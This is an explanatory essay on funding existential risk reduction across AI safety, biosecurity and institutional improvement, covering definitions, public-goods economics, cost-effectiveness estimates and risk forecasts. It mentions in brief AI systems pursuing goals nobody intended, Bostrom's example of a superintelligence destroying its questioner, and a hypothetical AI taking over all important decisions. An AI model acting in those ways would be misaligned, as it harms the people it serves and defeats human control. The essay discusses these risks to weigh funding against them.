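# Funding existential risk reduction: AI safety, biosecurity and better institutions as one portfolio

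## What the three causes are and what a joint portfolio means

Existential risk reduction is work that lowers the probability of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most of the people who stand to gain from it do not exist yet. Some private donors fund it, including longtermist funders, who give substantial weight to the effects of their grants on people in the far future. A number of these funders divide their money between three areas: making artificial intelligence safe, preventing catastrophic outbreaks of disease, and helping governments and other institutions deal better with large dangers.

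Such a funder has a fixed budget that can't cover every application. Reductions in extinction risk aren't sold, so the funder can't use prices to compare the value of a year of research on AI systems with that of a network of laboratories looking for new viruses, or a team that trains officials to plan for emergencies. It has to rely on uncertain estimates of how large each danger is and how far a grant would reduce it.

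### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and how badly they would affect each one. He calls a risk endurable if the people it strikes can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

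In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also included a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which nobody ever recovers and a dystopia with no way out. All three are permanent, so nobody can learn to manage these risks by trial and error.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term for the risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity can recover from it. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found several definitions in use but no settled one. One requires at least ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population. A later group of researchers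 proposed a quarter, to separate unprecedented disasters from those that people have already lived through. Existential risks are usually considered the most extreme global catastrophic risks, but Sundaram and Mani reserve "global catastrophic risk" for harms from which recovery is possible.

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. It would have at most a handful of precedents. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million in all. Sundaram and Mani give 100 million deaths, or 5.4% of the world's population, as the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza. In the podcast interview *How can we save the world?* (Clearer Thinking, 2021), Ord put the 1918 figure nearer 3% and thought that the Black Death came close to a tenth. More than seven billion people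 would survive the imagined pandemic, about as many as were alive in the mid-2010s, and they would still have their farms, libraries and power stations. It would become an existential catastrophe only if it set off something worse, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. Ord thinks such a collapse would be hard to cause, since civilisation arose independently in at least five places after the last ice age, but he also thinks it may be more likely than extinction.

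The choice of category can change which of two grants ranks higher. Suppose one grant removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of the pandemic just described, and another removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. In expectation, the first saves about 800,000 people now alive and the second about 80,000. A funder who counts only the living should choose the first grant, by a factor of ten. But only the second reduces the chance of an outcome that would prevent all later generations from existing, so a funder who gives those generations enough weight will choose it.

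*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's standard unnecessarily high and objects that it moves historical violence on a planetary scale into a lesser category. Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. The objection is stronger against a funder who treats the category as a complete ranking of what matters than against the definition itself. It also matters less in practice for biosecurity than elsewhere because, as Bostrom noted, the measures that contain ordinary epidemics also reduce the risk from the worst ones.

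### What each area includes

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, either by pursuing goals nobody intended or through human misuse. In an early example from Bostrom, a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Technical work includes training methods meant to give systems the intended goals, tools for understanding what happens inside a model, tests for dangerous abilities, and safeguards that limit the damage if the goals turn out wrong. Policy work covers rules and standards for the companies that build the systems. Research that only makes AI more capable does not count as AI safety. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Ord for Clearer Thinking, made much the same distinction when he said it was worth speeding up methods that explain what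 an AI system is doing without making it more powerful.

For these funders, biosecurity means protection against natural, accidental or deliberate biological events that cause a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani quote a widely accepted definition that covers sudden disasters beyond the collective capability of governments and the private sector to control, but they note that "sudden" may wrongly exclude a slow, transmissible chronic disease. Engineered pathogens worry longtermist funders most. Bostrom cited Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control, produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Grants pay for limits on dangerous research, checks on who buys synthetic DNA, vaccines, protective gear, stockpiles and early detection. Ord's favourite example of detection was metagenomic sequencing, which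 reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens. He thought a mature version could have identified an unknown relative of the SARS virus in Wuhan within a day, for around £100 a sample.

Institutional improvement aims to make governments, companies and international bodies better at foreseeing large risks, deciding what to do and responding. It includes forecasting units, emergency planning, scientific advice to ministries, and agreements between rival states. Bostrom counted peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper among the few things that are beneficial in almost every scenario. Ord's long-run goal is "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and institutions and norms exist to keep it low. Ord (2024) found in *The Precipice revisited*, an update to his book, that COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses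 in global institutions even as it spurred new methods of making vaccines. This area has the least clear boundaries of the three, since the sponsors of almost any good-government project could claim that it belongs here. The
 strength of that claim depends on how closely the project is linked to some very large risk.

AI policy could fall under AI safety or institutional improvement. It counts as AI safety if it targets only AI, like a law requiring developers to test their models before release. It counts as institutional improvement if it raises general competence, like a government office that forecasts technological shocks of every kind, even if its first assignment is AI. By the same rule, a law on screening orders for synthetic DNA is biosecurity. A few grants fit two causes. For example, testing whether an AI model can help a novice make a pathogen is both AI safety and biosecurity.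 The funder can use either label as long as it counts the benefit only once.

### Two senses of "joint portfolio"

In the weaker sense, a joint portfolio is a shared budget with one standard of comparison. AI safety, biosecurity and institutional projects draw on the same money, and a grant in one area has to be worth more than the grants it displaces in the others. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened to donors in the summer of 2026, works in roughly this way. The blogger thezvi, an evaluator for its first round, described the procedure in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Each participant draws a curve for every applicant, showing the value of giving that applicant more money. The participants then take turns giving to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on their own curves. The organisers expected the first round to distribute about $20 million.

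In the stronger sense, a joint portfolio is a set of grants whose values depend on one another. Suppose a network for detecting outbreaks would reduce risk by 2 units on its own, and a programme to help health ministries act on warnings would reduce it by 1 on its own. Together they would reduce it by 6, because the warnings would reach people who can use them. A funder who scored the two applications separately would expect a total reduction of 3 units, and might reject both.

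Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the amounts that go to AI safety, biosecurity and institutions, with *a* + *b* + *c* equal to the budget. If the areas do not affect one another, the total good is a sum, *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *h*(*c*), and the funder needs only a common unit for *f*, *g* and *h*. If they do affect one another, the total is some function *V*(*a*, *b*, *c*) that can't be split into separate terms, and the value of a biosecurity grant depends on what happens in the other two areas. A foundation does not have a joint portfolio in either sense if it fixes the three shares in advance and lets three teams spend them without comparing results.

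Both senses differ from the one used in finance. An investor buys many shares to reduce the variance of her own wealth, because a large loss would hurt her more than an equal gain would help, and she will often give up some expected return for a steadier one. The funder does not own the result of its grants. Also, if one company fails, the investor still has her shares in the others, whereas an AI catastrophe that ended civilisation would also wipe out whatever the biosecurity grants had achieved. Spreading grants across areas therefore does not insure against disaster in any one of them, and a funder needs some other reason to spread them. Writers on existential risk sometimes borrow the financial idea directly. *A critique of The Precipice chapter 6 the risk landscape* takes diversification to mean refuges on islands or settlements on other planets, which spread people rather than grants.

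### Marginal and average value

Comparing grants on one standard requires estimating how much good the next dollar would do, which is called marginal cost-effectiveness. This can differ greatly from the average for money already spent. Suppose an established programme has spent $10 million and reduced risk by 10 units, an average of 1 unit per million. It has already hired the best people and done the most urgent work, so another $1 million would reduce risk by only 0.2 units. A younger programme has spent $1 million and reduced risk by 0.6 units, and its next $1 million would reduce it by another 0.5. The older programme has the better average, but the next $1 million would do two and a half times as much good in the younger one.

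The answer also depends on how much money is available. Ord told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that people in the field were asking how to spend another million dollars, and that he had little idea how anyone would spend a billion a year. He guessed that broader work on peace and security could absorb large sums more easily than research on particular risks. If so, an area that isn't the best use of the next million dollars might still merit part of the next hundred million.

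### Where the grouping came from

All three areas appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper, but they do not yet stand out. His tentative ranking of sudden ways humanity might die out begins with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. The policy section recommends monitoring disease and stockpiling antidotes. It also recommends a framework for international action, because reducing existential risk is a global public good. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) extended Bostrom's grid of risks from the number of people alive to all the generations that might follow, which made it explicit that the main loss lies in the future. By then universities had begun to set up centres for the subject, first Oxford's Future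 of Humanity Institute in 2005 and then Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2011.

Ord's 2020 book ranked AI and engineered pandemics among the greatest existential risks. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with roughly 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He thought nanotechnology was unlikely to matter much for fifty years. These are personal judgements, and Sundaram and Mani report the criticism that they draw too little on the available evidence. Ord also wrote of a "portfolio" of efforts, asking how humanity as a whole should ideally divide them among the risks. He concluded that an individual donor should help move the world's actual spending towards that ideal.

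Grantmakers were funding work in this area before the book appeared. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile from February 2026, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute for work on AI risk about a decade earlier, and their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Soon afterwards Open Philanthropy, which advised the couple on their giving, was treating biosecurity and better decision-making as candidates for the same long-term share of the money. Funders with other motives have since grouped causes in a similar way. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million initiative on AI, biotechnology and the global governance of new technologies, which it justified on grounds of near-term security, with no appeal to the far future.

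The grouping is thus older than any worked-out argument for it. A funder who adopts it has three questions to answer. Why should private donors pay for protection that benefits everyone, when governments have far more money? How can a funder compare grants for AI research, vaccines and a forecasting office, when success in each case means that something does not happen? And does planning the three areas together do more good than funding only the best one?

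## Why existential risk reduction is underfunded

Protection against extinction is a public good, meaning that its supplier can't exclude anyone from it and one person can benefit from it without leaving less for others. A programme that stops an engineered pandemic also protects people in countries that paid nothing for it. No company can make much money by selling such protection, because people who don't pay get it anyway.

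The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. A shopper deciding whether to buy another loaf of bread compares its price with what the loaf is worth to her. But everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Society should keep buying until that sum has fallen to the cost of the next unit:

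*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

Here *MB*₁ is the first person's benefit from the next unit, *MB*₂ is the second person's, and so on, and *MC* is the cost of that unit.

### Free riding between countries

A national government can get near this condition by taxing its citizens, but nobody can tax countries. Suppose a programme would cost $10 billion and bring the world $100 billion in benefits, spread evenly over 25 countries, so that each received $4 billion. A country that paid the whole cost would lose $6 billion, so none would pay alone. If all 25 split the cost, each would pay $400 million and receive $4 billion in benefits, but each would do better still by free riding, which means letting the other 24 pay.

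Three countries could fund the programme by themselves and still come out ahead. Together they would gain $12 billion, which would leave each about $700 million better off after costs. The other 22 countries would gain $4 billion each without paying anything. Every government would rather be one of the 22, so each has a reason to wait for others to act.

Countries can buy more or less of most kinds of protection, and free riding leads them to buy too little. Suppose that when the world spends *G* billion dollars on disease surveillance, the next dollar is worth 2/*G* dollars to each of the 25 countries. A country acting for itself will add money only until the total reaches $2 billion, where its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Samuelson's condition, which counts the benefits to all 25 countries, requires 25 × 2/*G* = 1, or a total of $50 billion. Countries that each followed their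 own interests would therefore spend a twenty-fifth of the efficient amount.

### People who do not exist yet

A treaty that bound all 25 countries would still leave out future generations. Suppose a larger programme would cost $150 billion and bring $100 billion of benefits to people alive today and $900 billion to people not yet born. People alive today would together lose $50 billion by paying for it, however they split the cost. If the benefits to future people count in full, which many philosophers dispute, the programme is worth more than six times its cost.

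Future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them, as Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, pointed out in a May 2026 lecture (Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction*). He called extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of those with a stake in preventing it have not been born.

A government can make future people pay for a defence against existential risk by borrowing the money and leaving later taxpayers to repay it. But those taxpayers have no say in the decision, and the government may just as easily spend the money on its present voters.

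### How contributions add up

The damage from free riding depends on how countries' efforts combine. Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Scott Barrett later applied them to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?*. The level of protection depends on the total contribution in the "sum of efforts" case, the smallest contribution in the "weakest link" case, and the largest contribution in the "best shot" case.

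Laboratory security is close to a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where every landowner builds a stretch of sea wall, and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. In the same way, pathogens are most likely to escape from the least careful laboratory. If 99 laboratories working with a dangerous virus each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak every year, and one more has a 1 in 100 chance, that one laboratory accounts for about half of the total risk. A donor should look for such laboratories and pay for the training, equipment and inspections that would bring them up to the ordinary standard, because making a good laboratory excellent would reduce the total risk very little.

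Free riding is less tempting here because no country can rely on others to make up for its own neglect. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for improvements in poor ones, but money won't help if the government there refuses to let inspectors in.

A vaccine is a best-shot public good, because once one team has a formula that works, other countries can use it and the second-best formula adds little. Discovering a technique for making AI systems safe is similar. The donor should back a strong team that lacks money, or several teams that are trying different approaches. If three independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. A smaller copy of research that a large company already pays for would add much less. The donor may also have to pay to spread the result, because adoption is a weakest-link public good: a safety technique protects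 the world only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it.

The effectiveness of disease surveillance depends mostly on everyone's combined effort. Each hospital, airport or sewage plant that joins a network raises the chance of an early warning, whoever pays for it. Governments are therefore especially tempted to free ride, since each can rely on its neighbours' sampling instead of doing its own. A donor should buy coverage that no government would buy for its own citizens. Sampling at an airport where most passengers are changing planes would be a good candidate, because the people it protects live elsewhere.

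### When private money displaces public money

If a donor pays for sampling that a health ministry would have funded anyway, the donor in effect gives the ministry money to spend on something else. Economists call this crowding out. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published the standard model of it in 1986.

In their model, each person divides her wealth *w* between her own consumption and a gift to a public good. She cares about the total amount of the good, but not who paid for it, and she takes the gifts of others, *g*, as fixed. She is then in the same position as someone with wealth *w* + *g* who chooses the total herself, except that she can't choose a total below *g*.

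Suppose the government takes $100 from a donor in tax and spends it on the public good. Her wealth, *w*, falls by $100 and the amount that others provide, *g*, rises by $100. Because *w* + *g* stays the same, she wants the same total as before, so she cuts her own gift by $100, leaving the total unchanged. This holds only if she was giving at least $100. Taxing a person who gave nothing does raise the total, because she has no gift to cut.

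A new donor's gift usually crowds out only part of the other contributors' spending. Because the money comes from outside the group, it makes them better off, and they spend part of that gain on the public good and keep the rest. In the surveillance example, crowding out is complete because each country wants a total of $2 billion however rich it is. If a donor gave $1 billion, governments would cut their own spending from $2 billion to $1 billion. A gift would raise total spending only if it exceeded $2 billion.

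Crowding out is therefore the greatest risk for donors where governments already spend money or are about to. A gift cannot displace government spending where there is none and none is planned. The model also assumes that contributions add together. In a weakest-link problem, a gift can instead encourage government spending, because once a donor has paid to secure the worst laboratory, other governments get more protection from securing theirs.

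A donor can also draw in public money by making additional government spending more useful or a project less expensive for the government. Matching grants do this directly, and a successful trial can do it by showing officials that a method works. Suppose a $5 million trial raises the chance that a ministry will fund a $1 billion network from 10% to 15%. The donor has then moved $50 million of public money in expectation, ten times the gift. But the ministry would have spent that money on something else, so the donor should subtract the good it would have done there.

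### What people now alive would gain

The theory predicts that governments will spend too little, but not by how much. Several authors have tried to estimate the shortfall, and some argue that people alive today would gain from much higher spending, even if future generations counted for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the method that American agencies apply to road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They then list measures the government could take, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. The listed costs total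 about $320 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for biosecurity, and they allow for up to $400 billion.

They judge that the whole package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion today, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

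The value of a life and the discount rate are both cautious choices. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the package reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At $400 billion, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 points, or by 0.077 if only living Americans count. If it achieved half the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume, it would fail their test. They defend the assumption by asking readers to picture a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This states the assumption more clearly but isn't evidence that the measures work. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

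Their case for spending on pandemics is stronger because it can rest on a disaster that has already happened, rather than on a guess about the odds of an unprecedented one. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Reducing that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the biological measures cost.

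*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) also begins with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%, although Jones, a Stanford economist, does not claim that this was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

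Jones's model depends on estimates of how large the risk is and how well money reduces it. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations and concludes that spending 15.8% of GDP every year would be best. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very low or because money did little to reduce it.

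Jones's baseline result is hard to reconcile with his own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about a year and a half of output, yet he values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of output. The mismatch seems to arise because he counts the effect of ten years' spending but weighs it against the loss of a single year's consumption. A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per head, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. On those numbers, the best amount to spend is zero. Either the risk or the effectiveness of spending would have to be about two and a half times as high before the first dollar paid for itself. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and either would be high enough. Jones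 kept the 15.8% figure in a later draft, dated March 2025.

The two calculations differ most in how much they assume money can reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to reduce it by a tenth of a percentage point. In Jones's baseline case, a year of American GDP, or about $28 trillion, reduces it by a quarter of a point. By these figures, Shulman and Thornley's package is nearly thirty times as effective per dollar. The packages cover different risks, which may explain some of the gap, but neither figure was measured.

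Another approach is to estimate the value of removing the risk completely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that takes over all important decisions. It has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once, and if it doesn't, consumption grows by 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, an ideal planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid that risk. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption would grow back to its starting level in about seven years.

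Growiec and Prettner call their results "extremely sensitive" to θ, the number economists use for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The 87.5% figure assumes that θ is 1, in which case the same planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for the faster growth. If θ is 1.5, which they consider more realistic, the highest acceptable chance is 0.28%, and if θ is 2 it is about 0.001%. Their planner also counts an endless, though discounted, future, so the 87.5% is not an estimate of what people now alive would pay for their own sake. It also doesn't measure what a government's next billion dollars would achieve.

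### Why governments still hold back

If Shulman and Thornley are right, free riding only partly explains the underfunding. The United States would come out ahead by paying for their entire $400 billion package alone, so it has reason to act even if other countries refuse to contribute. Free riding does explain why a more expensive programme might fail, such as their example of one that costs $1 trillion for the same 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. That would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. If governments neglect even the $400 billion package, then either it achieves less than Shulman and Thornley believe or governments are failing to protect their own citizens.

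The Australian Treasury lecture gives several reasons to suspect that governments underfund existential risk reduction. Leigh argues that companies and states profit from powerful technology, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to their rivals and to later generations. The risks are also hard to estimate. Insurers and fire services can use long records to put the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, but there are no such records for human extinction. When prevention works, nothing happens, so ministers have little to show voters for the money. Voters also have little reason to study the subject, since none of them can do much about it alone.

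COVID-19 supports the political explanation. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all given governments warning, yet in early 2020 many rich countries didn't have enough protective equipment or testing capacity. Leigh doesn't try to measure how much of the shortfall comes from politics and how much from free riding. The split matters to donors because a treaty that shares the costs would help against free riding but do little about a government that ignores its own interests.

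### Should donors only lobby?

If governments ought to pay for existential risk reduction, donors could spend all their money on persuading them to do so. A $10 million campaign that raised the chance of government adopting Shulman and Thornley's package by 0.1 percentage points would increase expected government spending by $400 million, 40 times the campaign's cost. Persuasion also looks like the right remedy if the main obstacle is political neglect.

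But officials can't fund a programme until someone has designed it and worked out what it would cost. Shulman and Thornley could include a national wastewater network in their package because its proponents had already estimated that it would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. A government that decides to spend more on AI safety will need trained researchers to fund. Donors can pay for plans, trials and training while the politics is still unfavourable. If they wait until a campaign succeeds, the government may have nothing ready to fund.

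Donors should probably not ask governments to fund some projects. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges built to help civilisation recover from a disaster, which would do little for most people now alive. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for such projects, and would soon lose its voters' support. The authors think longtermists should ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test or that citizens are willing to pay for. Private donors can fund some of the rest, which Shulman and Thornley expect to be small because they think a policy based on cost-benefit tests would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

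The case for lobbying depends on governments acting on cost-benefit tests. Lobbying is attractive because governments neglect these risks, but that neglect also makes it likely to fail. Ministers who ignored a series of epidemics may also ignore a well-argued report. Lobbying therefore has to compete with research and trials for the same money.

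## How funders compare one grant with another

A funder choosing between a lobbying campaign, a research project and a trial needs to know how much good the next dollar would do in each. Comparing the problems these projects address is often easier than comparing the projects. Funders ask how much solving a problem would matter, how much progress extra work would make, and how much others already spend on it.

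### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky built a framework around these questions in about 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014. Each factor is a ratio:

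- Importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When a funder multiplies the three, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose engineered pandemics account for 200 basis points of existential risk (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), so solving 1% of the problem removes 2 basis points. Each 1% increase in spending solves another 0.01% of the problem. The world spends $200 million a year on it, so an extra $1 million is a 0.5% increase and removes 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 basis points. At that rate, removing one basis point costs $100 million.

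80,000 Hours, a careers charity, uses a points system for the same calculation in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Two extra points mean a tenfold increase, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A problem gets 14 points for scale if solving it would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, 6 for neglectedness if the world spends $100 million a year on it, and 4 for solvability if doubling that spending would solve 1% of it. With a total of 24, one extra worker reduces extinction risk by about a thousandth of a basis point. If that worker costs $100,000, the cost is again $100 million per basis point. The charity calls such absolute figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores for ranking.

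80,000 Hours also warns that informal versions of the framework can lead to double counting. Suppose two problems are equally important, and doubling the spending on either would solve 1% of it. The world spends $10 million on one and $100 million on the other, so the next $1 million does about ten times as much good in the smaller field. An informal assessor might give the smaller field a tenfold advantage for being neglected, then another for tractability because $1 million would solve ten times as much of the problem. She would conclude that the money does 100 times as much good there, when the correct figure is about 10. Cotton-Barratt's definition avoids this mistake because it measures tractability per percentage increase in resources, rather than per dollar.

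The boundaries of a problem affect its score too. A narrow, well-chosen problem usually looks better than a broad one, as malaria does next to global health. A funder also has to use the same boundaries for importance and neglectedness, which is hardest for institutional improvement. Civil services already employ millions of people to make government work, so the area will look far more neglected than it is if a funder compares the whole value of competent government with the small sums spent on planning for catastrophes. 80,000 Hours leaves indirect effort of this kind out of neglectedness and instead lowers the problem's score for solvability, since other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

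The framework works best where each doubling of spending achieves about as much as the last. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the counterexample of a pile of rubbish in a back garden. Each load costs about the same to remove, however many have already been removed, so past spending is little help in estimating the value of the next dollar.

A funder who can estimate all three ratios has already estimated how much good a dollar does. The framework is therefore most useful when it is easier to guess what doubling a whole field's funding would achieve than what one grant would. For a particular proposal, it is usually simpler to estimate the good done per dollar directly.

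### Dollars per basis point

The direct measure is the cost of removing one basis point of existential risk. Suppose a $20 million grant has a 5% chance of removing 2 basis points. In expectation it removes 0.1 basis points, so it costs $200 million per basis point.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 820,000 of them in expectation. At $200 million per basis point, that is about $244 a life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000. On these numbers, the grant is about twenty times as cost-effective as malaria nets, even for a funder who cares only about people now alive.

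Modest changes to the two guesses can reverse that result:

| Chance of success | Risk removed if it succeeds | Expected reduction | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 basis points | 1 basis point | $20 million | $24 |
| 5% | 2 basis points | 0.1 basis points | $200 million | $244 |
| 1% | 2 basis points | 0.02 basis points | $1 billion | $1,220 |
| 1% | 0.2 basis points | 0.002 basis points | $10 billion | $12,200 |

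The most and least favourable cases differ by a factor of 500, and a careful grantmaker could defend either. A randomised trial would give the ideal evidence, but *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that nobody can run one on copies of the world. Grantmakers can instead look at intermediate results, and they can lower an estimate according to how many people or steps the final result depends on.

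The 5% might come from a 50% chance that researchers develop a safeguard, a 20% chance that companies adopt it, and a 50% chance that it works in an emergency. The funder can find out within a few years whether the researchers succeeded and whether anyone adopted the safeguard, but it may never learn whether the safeguard would have prevented a catastrophe. If each of the three estimates was twice the true probability, the true chance of success was about 0.6%, and a basis point cost $1.6 billion.

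Funders also have to say what period a risk reduction covers. The charity analysts at SoGive collected other people's estimates in *thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. Most contributors seemed to mean cutting this century's total risk by one basis point, but one gave a separate range for cutting the yearly risk by a basis point for a hundred years. That would remove up to 100 basis points, so two people using the term "a basis point" can mean amounts that differ by up to a factor of 100 without noticing.

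### How large the risks are

The value of many grants depends on how large the risk is to begin with. A safeguard that would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred lowers the risk by 10 basis points if the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, but by only 0.1 basis points if the chance is 0.1%.

Early estimates were high. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had a 50% chance of collapsing by the end of the century. At a conference in Oxford in 2008, the median participant put the chance of human extinction at 19%. Ord's 2020 estimate was similar, at 1 in 6.

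The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and published the results in 2023. The tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The table compares their median estimates of extinction by 2100 with Ord's figures, which cover a full century and include existential catastrophes that leave survivors.

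| | AI | Engineered pandemics | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 1% |

A funder who trusts the superforecasters over the experts should reduce its estimate of AI risk by a factor of about eight, and its estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics by a factor of 100. Both kinds of grant then look worse, but AI safety looks much better relative to biosecurity. Ord and the experts put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from engineered pandemics, while the superforecasters put it at 38 times.

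More discussion has not settled the matter. In 2024 the same institute published a study of 22 people who had spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Specialists may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, which is weak evidence that they can predict unprecedented events decades away.

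There is much less dispute that human-caused risks to humanity are greater than natural ones. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) puts the natural risk of extinction at about one in a billion per year. It also points out that when one risk is far larger than the rest, cutting that risk by a tenth can do more good than halving all the others.

### When the value of the future cancels

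Estimating the value of all future generations is hard, but a funder can sometimes compare grants without doing it. Let *V* be the number of present and future lives that would be lost if humanity died out this century. If an AI safety grant removes 0.12 basis points of extinction risk and a biosecurity grant removes 0.1, they save 0.12 × *V*/10,000 and 0.1 × *V*/10,000 lives respectively. The AI grant does 1.2 times as much good whether *V* is ten billion or ten quadrillion.

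*V* no longer cancels if one grant also prevents smaller catastrophes. Suppose the biosecurity grant also takes one basis point off the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. That saves another 82,000 lives in expectation. The AI grant reduces extinction risk by 0.02 basis points more than the biosecurity grant, which is worth *V*/500,000 lives. The AI grant therefore does more good overall only if *V* exceeds 41 billion.

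Serious estimates fall on both sides of that line. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) compares two of them. The philosopher Will MacAskill imagines ten billion people living on Earth at a time for another 500 million years, which comes to 50 quadrillion future lives. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Adding the present population gives a *V* of at most 38 billion. A funder who accepts MacAskill's figure should choose the AI grant, and one who accepts Geruso and Spears's should choose the biosecurity grant.

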